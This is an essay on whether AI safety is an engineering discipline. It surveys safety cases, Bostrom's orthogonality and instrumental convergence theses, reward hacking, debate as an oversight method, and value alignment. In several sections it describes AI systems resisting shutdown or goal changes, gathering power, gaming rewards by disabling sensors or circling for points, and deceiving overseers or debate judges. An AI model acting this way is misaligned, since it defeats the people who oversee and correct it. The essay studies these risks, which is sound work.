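# Is AI Safety Only Engineering? The Philosophical Case for Opening the Field to Other Disciplines

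## What it means to call AI safety an engineering discipline

AI safety is the research field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Its members broadly agree on that definition but disagree about where the field ends. Some see it as a branch of engineering, related to the older work of making aircraft and nuclear reactors safe. Others hold that philosophers, lawyers and social scientists also do AI safety research, as full members of the field. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), defends this wider view at length.

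Some people who work on AI safety test models. Before a company releases a new language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot), its staff try to find out whether the model could help someone do serious damage. They ask it for dangerous instructions, try to trick it into answering when it refuses, and score the answers. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

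Other safety researchers never work with a model. They argue about whether a very capable AI system would try to gain power. The usual argument is roughly that developers are building systems that pursue long-term goals with less and less supervision, that training does not reliably give a system the goal its developers intended, and that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to interfere. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. A critic has to find the weak premise, for instance by asking whether what is true of most possible goals is also true of the goals that training produces. Research like this, which produces a definition, a distinction or an argument rather than an experiment or a built system, is called conceptual work.

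Still others draft rules. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention proposals to license models according to compute, which would require a developer to get permission to train a model using more than a set amount of calculation. Judging these proposals takes some knowledge of computer chips, but also a view on who would enforce the rule, what it would cost a small firm and whether a court would uphold it.

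All of this work aims to reduce harm from AI, which is enough for Harding and Kirk-Giannini to count it as AI safety research. Only the testing looks much like engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed papers, found a wide range of risks and motives. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the reviewers reported that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete way of reducing harm, and that very few deal explicitly with human extinction. The published core is therefore practical, but the sample probably favors practical work because arguments about power-seeking often appear in preprints and forum posts, which the reviewers want later reviews to include.

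### How safety engineering works

Safety engineering is much older than AI. Engineers developed it for systems whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and they use its terms more strictly than other people do. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines the main terms. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published the guide and confirmed it as current in July 2025. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a ladder can be safe even if people occasionally fall off it.

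Safety engineering begins with hazard identification. Engineers list who will use the system, who else it will affect, what it is for, and how people will predictably misuse it. Then they look for every way the system could cause harm, from installation to disposal. Testing a language model for dangerous answers is part of this step.

The next step is risk analysis, which assigns each hazard a likelihood and a severity. The simplest method is to multiply them. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 operations and injures one person causes an average of 0.001 injuries per operation. A fault that occurs once in a million operations and injures 1,000 people has the same average, though few people would see the two faults as equally bad.

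Multiplying probability by severity works even less well for the most extreme risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) observes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The paper's remedy is a principle from British safety regulation, which requires reducing each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This may not help, because if the loss is infinite, so is the gain from making it slightly less likely, and then no effort is disproportionate. Somebody has to decide to treat the loss as finite or to ignore very small probabilities, and the principle does not settle which.

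Engineers use the estimates to manage risk. They compare each risk with the level they have agreed to tolerate, and if it is too high, they change something and estimate again until it is tolerable. ISO/IEC rank designing the hazard out first, guards and protective devices second, and warnings to the user last, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For a language model, removing weapons research from the training data would be a design measure, a filter on the answers would be a guard, and a notice telling users to behave would be a warning. A named person or organisation, the risk owner, has to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk, or pay for more work.

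The last piece is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965 and that other industries followed. A safety case makes a top-level claim about the whole system and supports it with narrower claims, the reasoning that connects them, and test results and other data. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for an advanced AI system, in which the top-level claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They break this claim down by hazardous event and then by the controls in place during development, at release and afterwards. One of their two hazardous events is a model that deceptively appears to share its developers' goals.

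The AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. But Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI rely mostly on tests of a finished model. They write that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that test planes not crashing is only one part of the argument.

### A constructed example

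In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers 1,000,000 questions a month about medicine doses, and 0.01% of the answers, or 100, lead to harm. The company can add a filter that refuses questions that look risky. The filter reduces the harmful answers to 10 a month, but it also blocks 2% of all questions, or 20,000.

Engineering methods can do much of the work of assessing this trade-off. The filter prevents 90 cases of harm and refuses 20,000 questions, or about 222 for each case prevented. If each prevented case corresponds to one refused question, the other 19,910 people refused would have come to no harm. Some of them will ring a pharmacist and others will guess. If more than 90 of the 20,000, or 0.45%, come to harm because they got no answer, the filter does more harm than it prevents. ISO/IEC warn that a measure against one risk can create another intolerable one, and a company could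 measure how many people its refusals harm.

Now suppose a stricter filter reduces harm to 5 cases and blocks 10% of questions. It prevents five more cases than the first filter but refuses 80,000 more questions, or 16,000 for each additional case prevented. If the harm is a day of nausea, most people would call that grossly disproportionate. If it is death, many would not, and some would want the chatbot off the market. It might also matter who the five people are. More arithmetic can't settle whether the refusals are disproportionate, because that depends on how much an unanswered question matters compared with an injured person.

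A safety case for the chatbot would have the same gap. Its top claim might be that the chatbot is acceptably safe for answering adults' dosage questions with the first filter on. Test data can support the claim that harm stays at or below 10 cases a month, but not that this level is acceptable.

Safety engineers themselves say that acceptable risk depends on social values. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025), a safety engineer at the University of York, calls the acceptability of risk "a complex social notion not a technical one", and asks "acceptable risk to whom" and given what else. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the word "safety" has gradually widened in talk about AI. They write that decisions about acceptability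 involve value judgements, which engineers base on existing good practice. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, thinks even the car industry's usual test, the absence of unreasonable risk, sets the bar too low. He compares it to calling food "non-toxic", which is better than "poison" but falls short of the "edible" that most people would want.

It is not settled who should judge whether the risks of advanced AI are acceptable. In aviation and nuclear power, the people who make this judgement use explicit numerical limits. Bengio and colleagues found that AI developers' safety policies typically have none. There is also no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk.

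The example makes the engineering look easier than it is, because it takes the 0.01% figure as given. Habli points out that the makers of general-purpose models often avoid naming a purpose for them, and that the firms building products on these models seldom have enough access to the models or their training data to estimate the likelihood of harm.

This is consistent with AI safety being engineering, since bridge builders also work to a level of risk that somebody had to choose. But the example shows that a safety engineer who has done everything right still needs to know how much risk is acceptable, which engineering methods do not determine.

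### Three claims in one sentence

"AI safety is engineering" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the others.

Calling AI safety an engineering discipline can mean that engineering methods are useful to it, which almost nobody in the dispute denies. People disagree about how far those methods apply. Safety cases, the engineer's main tool, were developed for systems with clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes modern AI as the opposite on each count, because abilities emerge unpredictably from training, behaviour varies with the wording of a question, and risks shift whenever someone adapts the model. The paper extends the method with new templates, and one of its five types of argument is "normative", meaning an argument about what ought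 to be so, which shows that even a sympathetic update of the method has to include reasoning about values.

Calling AI safety an engineering discipline can mean that engineers should have the authority to set the field's priorities, including which hazards to study first, how much risk to accept, and when a model is ready. Someone could agree that the argument about power-seeking is AI safety research and still want engineers to decide how much of the budget it gets. Engineers may well be the best judges of which tests are worth running, but they have no special standing to decide how many refusals are acceptable to prevent an injury. Habli, for example, wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in that decision.

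Calling AI safety an engineering discipline can also mean that work using other methods does not belong to the field. This is the only reading that excludes anything. Under it, testing models counts as AI safety, but the argument about power-seeking and the licensing rule do not. Harding and Kirk-Giannini attack this claim. They read the slogan this strongly because, if it meant only that AI safety tries to prevent harm, as safety engineering does, it would not be specific to engineering.

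The usefulness of engineering to AI safety does not justify excluding other disciplines. Statistics is indispensable to medicine, but a surgeon who never runs a regression is still practising medicine. Writers who connect AI safety with safety engineering also mean different things by it. Fearnley and Habli list some who trace the field's historical roots to safety engineering, some who call it a special case of safety engineering, some who want it to keep borrowing lessons, and some who would fold it in completely. Neither a shared history nor borrowing excludes anyone. Folding the field in completely might, but how many people it excludes depends on how broad safety engineering is, and Feakins and colleagues count human factors, organisational culture and the study of safety arguments as parts of it. An engineer who says that AI safety is engineering may therefore mean something broader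 than a philosopher assumes.

### What depends on the boundary

Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that this dispute is only about a label. Their position is well supported, since it draws on what sociologists have long said about academic disciplines. A field's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with and which standards they apply to each other's papers.

The effect of calling AI safety an engineering discipline is plainest in funding. A foundation with a budget for AI safety has to decide whether a philosopher's application is eligible before judging its quality. In publishing, a reviewer who expects an experiment will see little value in a paper whose result is a conceptual distinction. A company that wants "safety researchers" and means engineers will write its job advertisement for engineers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to companies that keep separate teams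 for "ethics" and "safety", which makes the division part of the company's structure.

UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that on 12 February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly appointed a 40-person scientific panel to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year. The biographies in the UN's *Panel Members* suggest that most of them work in computer science or AI. They describe one member, Mark Coeckelbergh, as a philosopher, and one of the two chairs, Maria Ressa, as a journalist. The panel covers AI in general, so its make-up is weak evidence about AI safety in particular. But it does show how few seats go to people outside the technical fields, and so how much it matters who counts as an expert when governments seek advice.

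Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 assessment to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. They did so partly to complement the UN panel's work, and their senior advisers still include the economist Daron Acemoglu as well as the safety engineer John McDermid. They chose the scope by kind of harm, whereas choosing it by engineering method would include an engineer's test for bias and exclude a philosopher's paper on extinction.

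Lawmakers adopt whichever definition of safety their advisers use. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares the White House's blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with California's bill SB 1047, which assume different ideas of what a safe model is. A model could satisfy the bill but fall short of the blueprint's principle of safe and effective systems, or follow the blueprint and still cause what the bill calls critical harm.

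## 2011 to 2016: safety engineering is proposed in place of machine ethics

In 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a new field called "AI safety engineering" as an alternative to machine ethics, the project of building machines that make moral judgements. Researchers in machine ethics were asking, for example, which moral theory to program into a robot. A utilitarian robot would choose whatever action does the most good overall, while a Kantian robot would follow only rules it could want everyone to follow. In the published version of the proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) called machine ethics "a wrong approach".

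### The case against moral machines

Yampolskiy complains that most papers on machine ethics are "purely philosophical in nature" and do little except repeat that machines need ethics and argue about which kind. He thinks this argument can't end, because ethical norms are not universal and so no moral code could satisfy humanity as a whole. He also rejects copying human behaviour, since people sometimes act immorally and nobody should accept that from a machine. He concludes that machines should be "inherently safe and law abiding" rather than moral agents.

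The law-abiding part comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length. Hanson compares living alongside very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect her property, even if they don't share her values. In the same way, people and robots could want very different things and still get along, as long as they obey laws that both accept.

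Yampolskiy's argument is strongest where it explains why law might succeed where morality fails. People who disagree about abortion or eating meat still live under one set of laws. But laws differ between countries and permit plenty of harm, so a law-abiding machine could still ruin somebody's life. If legislators respond by writing new laws for machines, they will have to argue about what machines ought to be allowed to do, which is the argument Yampolskiy hoped to avoid.

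Defining "safe" raises the same difficulty, since the level of risk that safety engineers call tolerable depends on a society's values. If disagreement about values rules out a moral code for machines, it should also rule out an agreed level of risk. Yet aviation has numerical risk limits, which surely don't please everybody, so imperfect agreement might be good enough for a moral code too.

Yampolskiy himself relies a good deal on philosophy. Two of the ideas he lists for keeping a powerful AI cut off from the world come from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers. He wants his safety engineers to know the latest developments in machine ethics. He also argues that research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can solve problems of every kind, is unethical. He writes that such a system could drive humans to extinction and might be conscious, in which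 case experiments could make it suffer. He therefore wants review boards, like those in medicine, with the power to restrict funding or ban a project. This is a moral argument, and he evidently expects readers to accept it even though ethical norms are not universal.

A page later he argues that robots should have no rights because machines can't feel pain or, less controversially, because people can design them not to. That is hard to reconcile with the worry about suffering, unless designers can tell which designs would feel something. Whether designers can tell is a question in the philosophy of mind, and one of the two works he cites for the claim about pain is by the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

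Yampolskiy is less hostile to philosophy than his paper's title suggests. He asks that philosophical discussion "be supplemented" by scientific work, and he wants practising computer scientists to join a subject that had belonged to theoreticians and philosophers. He argues that engineering is useful, but he doesn't exclude anyone from the subject.

### The concession about autonomous machines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, later published an interview with Roman Yampolskiy. In *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, he explains that safety engineering treats an AI system as a product. The only concern is product liability, and the test is whether the system strictly follows its formal specification. As an example, he contrasts a fully autonomous military drone, which has to judge which humans are enemies worth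 killing, with one that can find targets but needs a person to decide to fire.

The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, calls the two approaches complementary. He thinks safety engineering may be enough for the limited systems of the day. He expects its constraints to fail on fully autonomous machines with general intelligence, so people would have to make sure those machines want what people want. Yampolskiy concedes that safety engineering "can only work on AIs which are not fully autonomous". He adds that fully autonomous machines can never be safe and that nobody should build them.

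He gives two main reasons. Human values are inconsistent and keep changing, so nobody could program them into a machine. Even if somebody could, nobody could prove that a machine which keeps rewriting itself would still hold them. The second reason undercuts his own paper, in which he set the field a "grand challenge" of building self-improving systems that could produce a checkable proof of their safety at every generation.

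The two men also disagree about whether a very intelligent machine would keep the goals its makers gave it. Yampolskiy points to people who grow up with serving God as an ultimate goal and later reason their way out of it. He expects a superintelligent machine to treat its "soft spot for humans" as the same kind of bias. Muehlhauser, a former Christian, replies that rationality is relative to an agent's goals, so a machine that valued human flourishing for its own sake would have no reason to regard that preference as irrational. He says that humans change their ultimate goals, but a machine with a cleaner design might not. The dispute is about what rationality requires of an agent, and no test available at the time could have settled it.

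Muehlhauser then asks whether any winning options are left, and Yampolskiy says he sees none that is permanent and completely safe. A worldwide ban is conceivable, but he thinks it neither practical nor desirable, and he would not be surprised if the first such AI were built in somebody's garage. If he is right about that, a field that covers only limited machines leaves out the ones he fears most.

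### Machines that want the right things

Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox expanded the paper into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which tries to cover those machines. It keeps the name of the field and much of the wording but changes the proposal. They argue that Hanson's reasoning fails for machines far more capable than people, because such a machine could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would need nothing that humans could offer in trade. Rules would also fail, because a machine cleverer than the people who wrote them could find a way around them. Yampolskiy and Fox therefore replace "safe and law abiding" with "stable and safe", and say that the machine "must want to cooperate".

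They write that a machine that cared only about happiness might reduce people to passively receiving electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. A machine's goals would therefore have to cover the whole range of human values at once. They accept that these values are complex and inconsistent, and that designing an ethical system for such a machine leads to "areas inadequately explored by philosophers to date".

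The joint paper repeats Yampolskiy's claim that no single code could satisfy everyone, but then calls for machines with "human-friendly values", which is quite close to what he had attacked. The difference is that the designers, rather than the machine, would settle the values beforehand and, ideally, prove that the machine keeps them. This only moves the moral work from the machine to its designers. One revised sentence shows the change. Yampolskiy had written that, in general, a machine should never be in a position to make a non-trivial moral judgement about people. Yampolskiy and Fox add "unless we are confident", preferably with mathematical certainty, that people would truly consider the judgement ethical.

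### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Yampolskiy and Fox needed a reason to think that a superintelligent machine would not simply become wise and kind, and they took it from arguments that philosophers and computer scientists had been developing since the 2000s. Bostrom (2012) stated these arguments as two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*, and most people now cite them in that form.

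Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible mind at nearly every point. For example, a highly intelligent mind could care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

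The obvious objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Bostrom first answers with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis does not depend on Hume, because even if some beliefs do motivate action, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or a very intelligent mind might never acquire them. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner.

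This answer succeeds partly because it defines intelligence as only skill at getting what one wants, and that skill doesn't settle what to want. Someone who thinks that fully understanding pain includes seeing that it is bad would say that the pi machine's understanding is incomplete. Bostrom can accept this, because such a machine could still be very powerful.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they are useful for almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made this point earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless somebody explicitly counteracted the tendency. The pi machine would have reasons to do both even if it didn't fear death or enjoy wealth, because it can calculate more digits if it stays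 switched on and has more computers. It also has a reason to prevent anybody from giving it a new goal, since it would then calculate fewer digits.

Giving a machine a modest goal may not help. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the machine has no other use for the resources, it never has a reason to stop.

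Bostrom qualifies the thesis. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it. Gathering resources might not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks efficient technology or has equally powerful rivals. His most dramatic examples assume a single superintelligence that nobody can oppose.

Neither thesis implies that dangerous AI is likely. Orthogonality concerns possible minds, so it would still be true if every AI ever built were kind. The case for danger also assumes that developers can't reliably give a system the goal they intend, and that the system will pursue whatever goal it has single-mindedly. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) questions the second assumption. Writers in this period treated a superintelligence as something that always picks the action with the best expected result, yet humans, the most generally intelligent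 species known, do not obviously behave that way. Philosophers have since examined instrumental convergence much more closely.

Because Bostrom ran no experiments and built nothing, Harding and Kirk-Giannini name both theses as work that a strict engineering definition of AI safety would exclude. They also list Yampolskiy and Fox among the writers who connect AI safety with safety engineering. But Yampolskiy and Fox rely on Omohundro for the claim that a machine would protect its goals, and on a version of orthogonality for the claim that its goals need not favour humans. A definition that excluded Bostrom's work would therefore also exclude the reasons Yampolskiy and Fox gave for needing AI safety engineering.

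### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Burden et al. describe research before 2014 as largely theoretical. That changed as deep learning, the training of large neural networks, gave researchers capable systems to experiment on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned several older worries into problems that machine learning researchers could work on. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

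The change of style was deliberate. In Conn's *Transcript* (2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei said he had found Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system people were actually building. Olah (2016) announced the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

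Amodei and colleagues limit themselves to accidents, by which they mean unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They illustrate five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Avoiding reward hacking: the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
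- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in an office, and its habits are dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking happen when the designer has written down the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designer knows the right objective but checking it often is impractical. Exploration and distributional shift cause problems because of how the robot learns, even when the objective is correct.

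### Reward hacking, from argument to experiment

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward, and training pushes it towards whatever earns more. Suppose the robot gets one point for every minute in which its camera shows no mess, and the office takes 50 minutes to clean. In an hour, the robot earns 10 points if it cleans the office and 60 if it turns its camera off instead.

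Amodei and colleagues argue that the problem is more general than this particular mistake, which a sensible designer would fix. The robot sees only part of the office, and its reward has to depend on what it sees. Measures also stop working when a system optimizes for them hard enough, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if using bleach earned reward, it might pour the bleach down the drain. They suggest testing training methods in simulated worlds where an agent can tamper with its own perception, to see whether any method produces an agent that keeps pursuing its goal in the world outside that perception.

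Within months, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gave an example from a simpler world, the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained a program to play the game. They wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but, as DeepMind (2020) explains, the reward came from hitting targets along the course. According to the Manhattan Institute, the boat found a lagoon with three targets and circled it endlessly, hitting the targets, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

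OpenAI came across this behavior while running new experiments with its training software, so the incident demonstrates a problem but doesn't test a remedy. It is good evidence that reward hacking needs neither superintelligence nor malice. It is much weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, since the boat gathered no resources beyond points and did nothing to avoid being switched off. It also counts against the standard that Yampolskiy gave MIRI, because the boat did exactly what its formal specification rewarded and the specification was wrong.

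Mathematicians could now work on the problem too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a stand-in reward unhackable if improving on it can never lower the true reward. When the program may choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, two rewards that rank behaviours differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that it scores all behaviours equally. Useful unhackable pairs become possible if the program can choose only from a limited set of behaviours.

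### What the five problems left out

Machine learning researchers gained problems on which they could run tests and compare results, but they still had conceptual work to do, as the vase example shows. Listing every object the robot mustn't break is hopeless, so Amodei and colleagues consider penalising any "change to the environment". If that means any difference from how the room looked at the start, the robot will also try to stop people from changing things. They then consider comparing the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. But a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Whether a spinning fan counts as constant change or no change also depends on how one describes the room.

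Even a perfect definition of change would not be enough, because some changes are welcome. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) concludes that the robot would have to understand the value of everything around it relative to the importance of its task. On this account, even a cleaning robot needs some of the judgement that Yampolskiy had wanted machines to do without.

Other topics did drop out. None of the five problems is about a machine seeking power, and Amodei and colleagues mention shutdown only in passing. They treat privacy, fairness, security, deliberate abuse, transparency and policy as related problems outside their subject, although they call research on them urgent and expect useful overlap. Some failures fall on both sides of this line. Amodei tells the risk researcher Seth Baum, in Conn's transcript, that his interest in safety grew partly from a Google photo system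 that labelled people of colour as gorillas. He saw a faulty classifier and faulty training data, which makes it an accident, but it is also an obvious case for research on fairness. Later surveys defined the field more broadly. One from 2022, cited in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), added monitoring and systemic effects.

The definition of an accident also leaves out harms that a system's designer intended or knowingly accepted, because it compares what the system does with what the designer had in mind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) makes this objection and compares three of the five problems with real failures. One is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Testing an unfinished car on public roads is a clear case of unsafe exploration, and the software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.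 But the company expected failures and had put an operator in the car, who was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. US accident investigators attributed the crash to Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety needs a wider, sociotechnical framing that considers a system together with the people and organisations around it. Their argument is a stronger objection to a list made up only of machine learning problems than to safety engineering, which some engineers say already includes organisational culture and human error.

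## 2019 to 2023: the first arguments for bringing in other disciplines

Between 2019 and 2023, several writers argued that machine learning researchers could not make AI safe by themselves. They disagreed about who else was needed: psychologists, moral philosophers, anyone willing to reason about systems that don't exist yet, or experts on institutions.

### Experiments on people

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argue for involving psychologists and other social scientists in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Their premise is that human values are too complex to write down as rules. Developers can instead ask people many questions about which of two answers or actions is better, and train a system to act on what it learns from the replies.

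This works only if the replies are good, and Irving and Askell give several reasons they might not be. People have biases, they lack expert knowledge, and some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, are too big for anyone to think through. The way a researcher asks also matters, since someone may answer better after hearing an argument than when asked directly. Improving the learning algorithm won't reveal how much better, because that is a fact about human psychology. Irving and Askell conclude that the field needs experiments on people, run by researchers who know how to design them.

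"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" focuses mainly on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, a person asks where to go on vacation, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali. The Alaska system points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and it wins if its opponent has no answer.

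Debate is attractive because a judge can often follow an argument that she could not have come up with. Irving and Askell hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win. But a system wins by convincing the judge, so a judge who likes having her prejudices confirmed would train the systems to confirm them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would improve the answers if the judge was good enough and make them worse otherwise, and they did not know whether most people were good enough.

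In 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the AI's part. One debater tells the truth, another lies, and a third person judges. The experiment needs a question whose answer the experimenters know but the judge doesn't, and the judge must be able to check at least a few facts.

They had already tried a simple version of debate. Two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it. At the end each debater could reveal one pixel, the only move that could not be a lie. In informal play the honest debater usually won, by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller parts of the picture until one pixel was enough to expose the lie. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. This works because people find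 it hard to lie that fast, so it might not work on an AI system.

Debates between experts were less reassuring. In one, about theoretical computer science, the layperson believed the dishonest debater after misunderstanding the question, which the honest debater didn't notice. In the next, about quantum computers, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater. Two informal debates are little evidence that the method works, but they suggest that small details of procedure might decide the outcome, and experimental psychologists know how to test such details.

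The main objection, which Irving and Askell raise themselves, is that people are poor substitutes for advanced AI. A human debater may lie badly for lack of practice, so honest debaters could win in experiments with people but lose to an AI trained to debate. They answer that a comparison between two debate formats may carry over to AI even if the success rates don't, and that a negative result would be easier to believe than a positive one. The second point seems right. If a human liar can fool the judges, a more skilful AI presumably can too, but judges who see through a human liar might still be fooled by the AI.

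OpenAI took the argument seriously enough to start the research, and Irving and Askell announced that it was hiring full-time social scientists. Language models can now argue in ordinary language, so people no longer need to stand in for them. The question about judges remains, and it has become more pressing because developers have come to rely on human judgements to train language models. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's preferences between a model's answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions to adjust the first model.

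In a study presented at the workshop, researchers at Google DeepMind ran focus groups with people from four marginalised groups in the United States and turned the discussions into rules for a model. These rules differed in important ways from those that developers had used. This supports Irving and Askell's premise that the results of collecting human judgements depend on whom one asks and how, although it doesn't show whether honest debaters win.

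### Choosing the values

Irving and Askell write mostly about aligning a system with one person, because that is already hard. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asks what a system should do when people want different things, or want something bad. He divides alignment into a technical part, how to give a system values so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, what those values should be. He doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", some researchers' assumption that they could solve the technical part first and load in the values later.

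Gabriel's reason is that training methods may favour some moral theories over others. Maximising a reward, as in reinforcement learning, fits utilitarianism better than it fits rights, which are supposed to forbid certain acts however much good they would do. Suppose a designer tries to protect privacy by subtracting 1,000 points whenever the system reads a private letter. If reading a letter would earn the system 1,001 points, it will still read it. An infinite penalty would prevent that, but the slightest chance of a violation would outweigh everything else. Some methods add firm constraints to the maximising, but Gabriel notes that designers have to specify them fully in advance and that the system tends to satisfy them only approximately.

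The other obvious option is to let the system learn values by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system works out from a person's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing. But somebody still has to decide whose behaviour it should watch, and whether to include cruel people. People also do things they shouldn't, so even a perfect record of what they do wouldn't establish what a machine ought to do.

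The same problem arises with opinions. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) discuss the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save. Most of the preferences were unsurprising, such as saving more lives over fewer, but people in poorer countries tended to give extra weight to the lives of those with high status. That view is hard to defend, even though many people hold it.

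Gabriel also distinguishes six things that "aligned" could mean. These could call for different actions if, for example, a man with a drinking problem told his shopping assistant never to let the house run out of wine, because he had guests coming on Saturday.

- Instructions: the assistant keeps buying wine for ever, because that is literally what he said.
- Intentions: it buys enough for Saturday.
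- Revealed preferences: his past orders show that he drinks a bottle every night, so it buys enough for that as well.
- Informed preferences: it buys what he would want if he reasoned well and knew all the facts, including the state of his liver. This might be less wine, but well-informed people sometimes want to drink too.
- Interests: it buys none, because drinking is bad for him.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do. On John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they wish unless they harm others, it buys the wine after all, unless perhaps he plans to drive his guests home.

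Gabriel prefers values, because moral principles can leave room for a user's instructions and still rule some of them out. He looks for a fair way to choose these principles, because he doesn't think designers should search for the one true moral theory. Even if they found it, they couldn't persuade everybody, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. The options he considers are human rights, the principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society, and methods of combining people's views, including voting.

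None of these is easy. Rights against violence have wide support but don't determine which useful things an assistant should do first. Voting can fail to produce a winner even with three voters. If one ranks three principles A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

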